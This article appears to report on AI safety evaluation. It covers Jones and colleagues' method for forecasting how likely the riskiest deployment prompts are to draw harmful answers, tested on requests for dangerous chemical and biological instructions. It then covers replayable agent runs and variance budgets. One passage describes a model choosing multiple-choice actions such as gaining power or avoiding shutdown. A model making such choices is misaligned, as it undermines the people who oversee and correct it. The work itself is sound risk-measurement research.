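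Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred produces the harmful answer once in 100 million attempts on average, and the riskiest in a thousand produces it once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, and on this curve it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then produce the harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in 10. All thousand test prompts could therefore look harmless even though wider use would include a prompt that often produces the harmful answer.

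Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the probabilities of its tokens, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from 100 to 1,000 of them. The experiments used Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of two of them.

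The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, that share rose to 86 percent. A simpler method fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of concentrating on the highest ones. It underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

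The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and truth was less than 2 percentage points.

A more realistic experiment counted any answer that contained a key term from the instructions. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 75 percent of the time the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's probability would exceed one half. Sampling on this scale would be expensive for agents, whose runs can take many thousands of tokens. Jones and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

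They also tested the method on a model's own harmful choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of instructions from imaginary developers. The forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The average error rose to 14 points on questions for which no instructions in the test set had made the harmful choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because the test has shown no failure yet.

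The method assumes that the prompts after release resemble those in the test, which may be wrong if users find new applications or attackers adapt. The curve also depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set could produce a noticeably different forecast.

Across many prompts, a model can produce harmful answers even when no single prompt looks dangerous. If a million prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about ten will. People who want to misuse a model can also retry, so safety tests should count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works.

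### What repeatable output is good for

A developer investigating a failed run wants to reproduce the failure. With a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels, the developer can replay the run, change one instruction and see whether the change fixes the problem. Without these controls, the second run might succeed only because the model drew different tokens. An auditor can likewise rerun a recorded request to confirm that the model produced the answer on file.

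Even when the arithmetic is repeatable, a developer needs a record of everything an agent received to replay its run, because the web pages and databases it read may have changed since. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* usefully recommends that test reports state how complete each run's record is.

Some users can tolerate variation within limits. Nicholson describes a variance budget, which sets in advance how much the output may vary before someone has to act. Khatchadourian and Franco, who proposed it, suggest a limit of 5 percent either way for generated figures in finance. A company that uses a model to suggest advertising slogans could allow far more variation, and would probably want it.

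Also, a repeatable system guarantees the same output only for identical input. In Nicholson's experiment at temperature 0, replacing a few words in the prompts with synonyms raised the number of distinct answers per hundred runs from 24 to 57 for gpt-4o-mini and from 9 to 27 for Llama3.1-8b. Many of these answers may have differed only in wording. But Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction can change whether an agent succeeds, so two customers who ask for the same thing in different words may get different treatment even from a perfectly repeatable system.

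Repeatable output can also hide mistakes. Suppose an insurer's agent decides each claim correctly 90 percent of the time. If the insurer fixes the seed and the arithmetic, about one claim in ten gets a wrong decision, and every rerun repeats it. With fresh draws, at least one of two further runs would disagree with a wrong first decision 99 percent of the time, and the insurer could have a person review those claims. As with majority voting, this doesn't catch errors the agent makes every time, which the insurer will find only by checking decisions against the policy.
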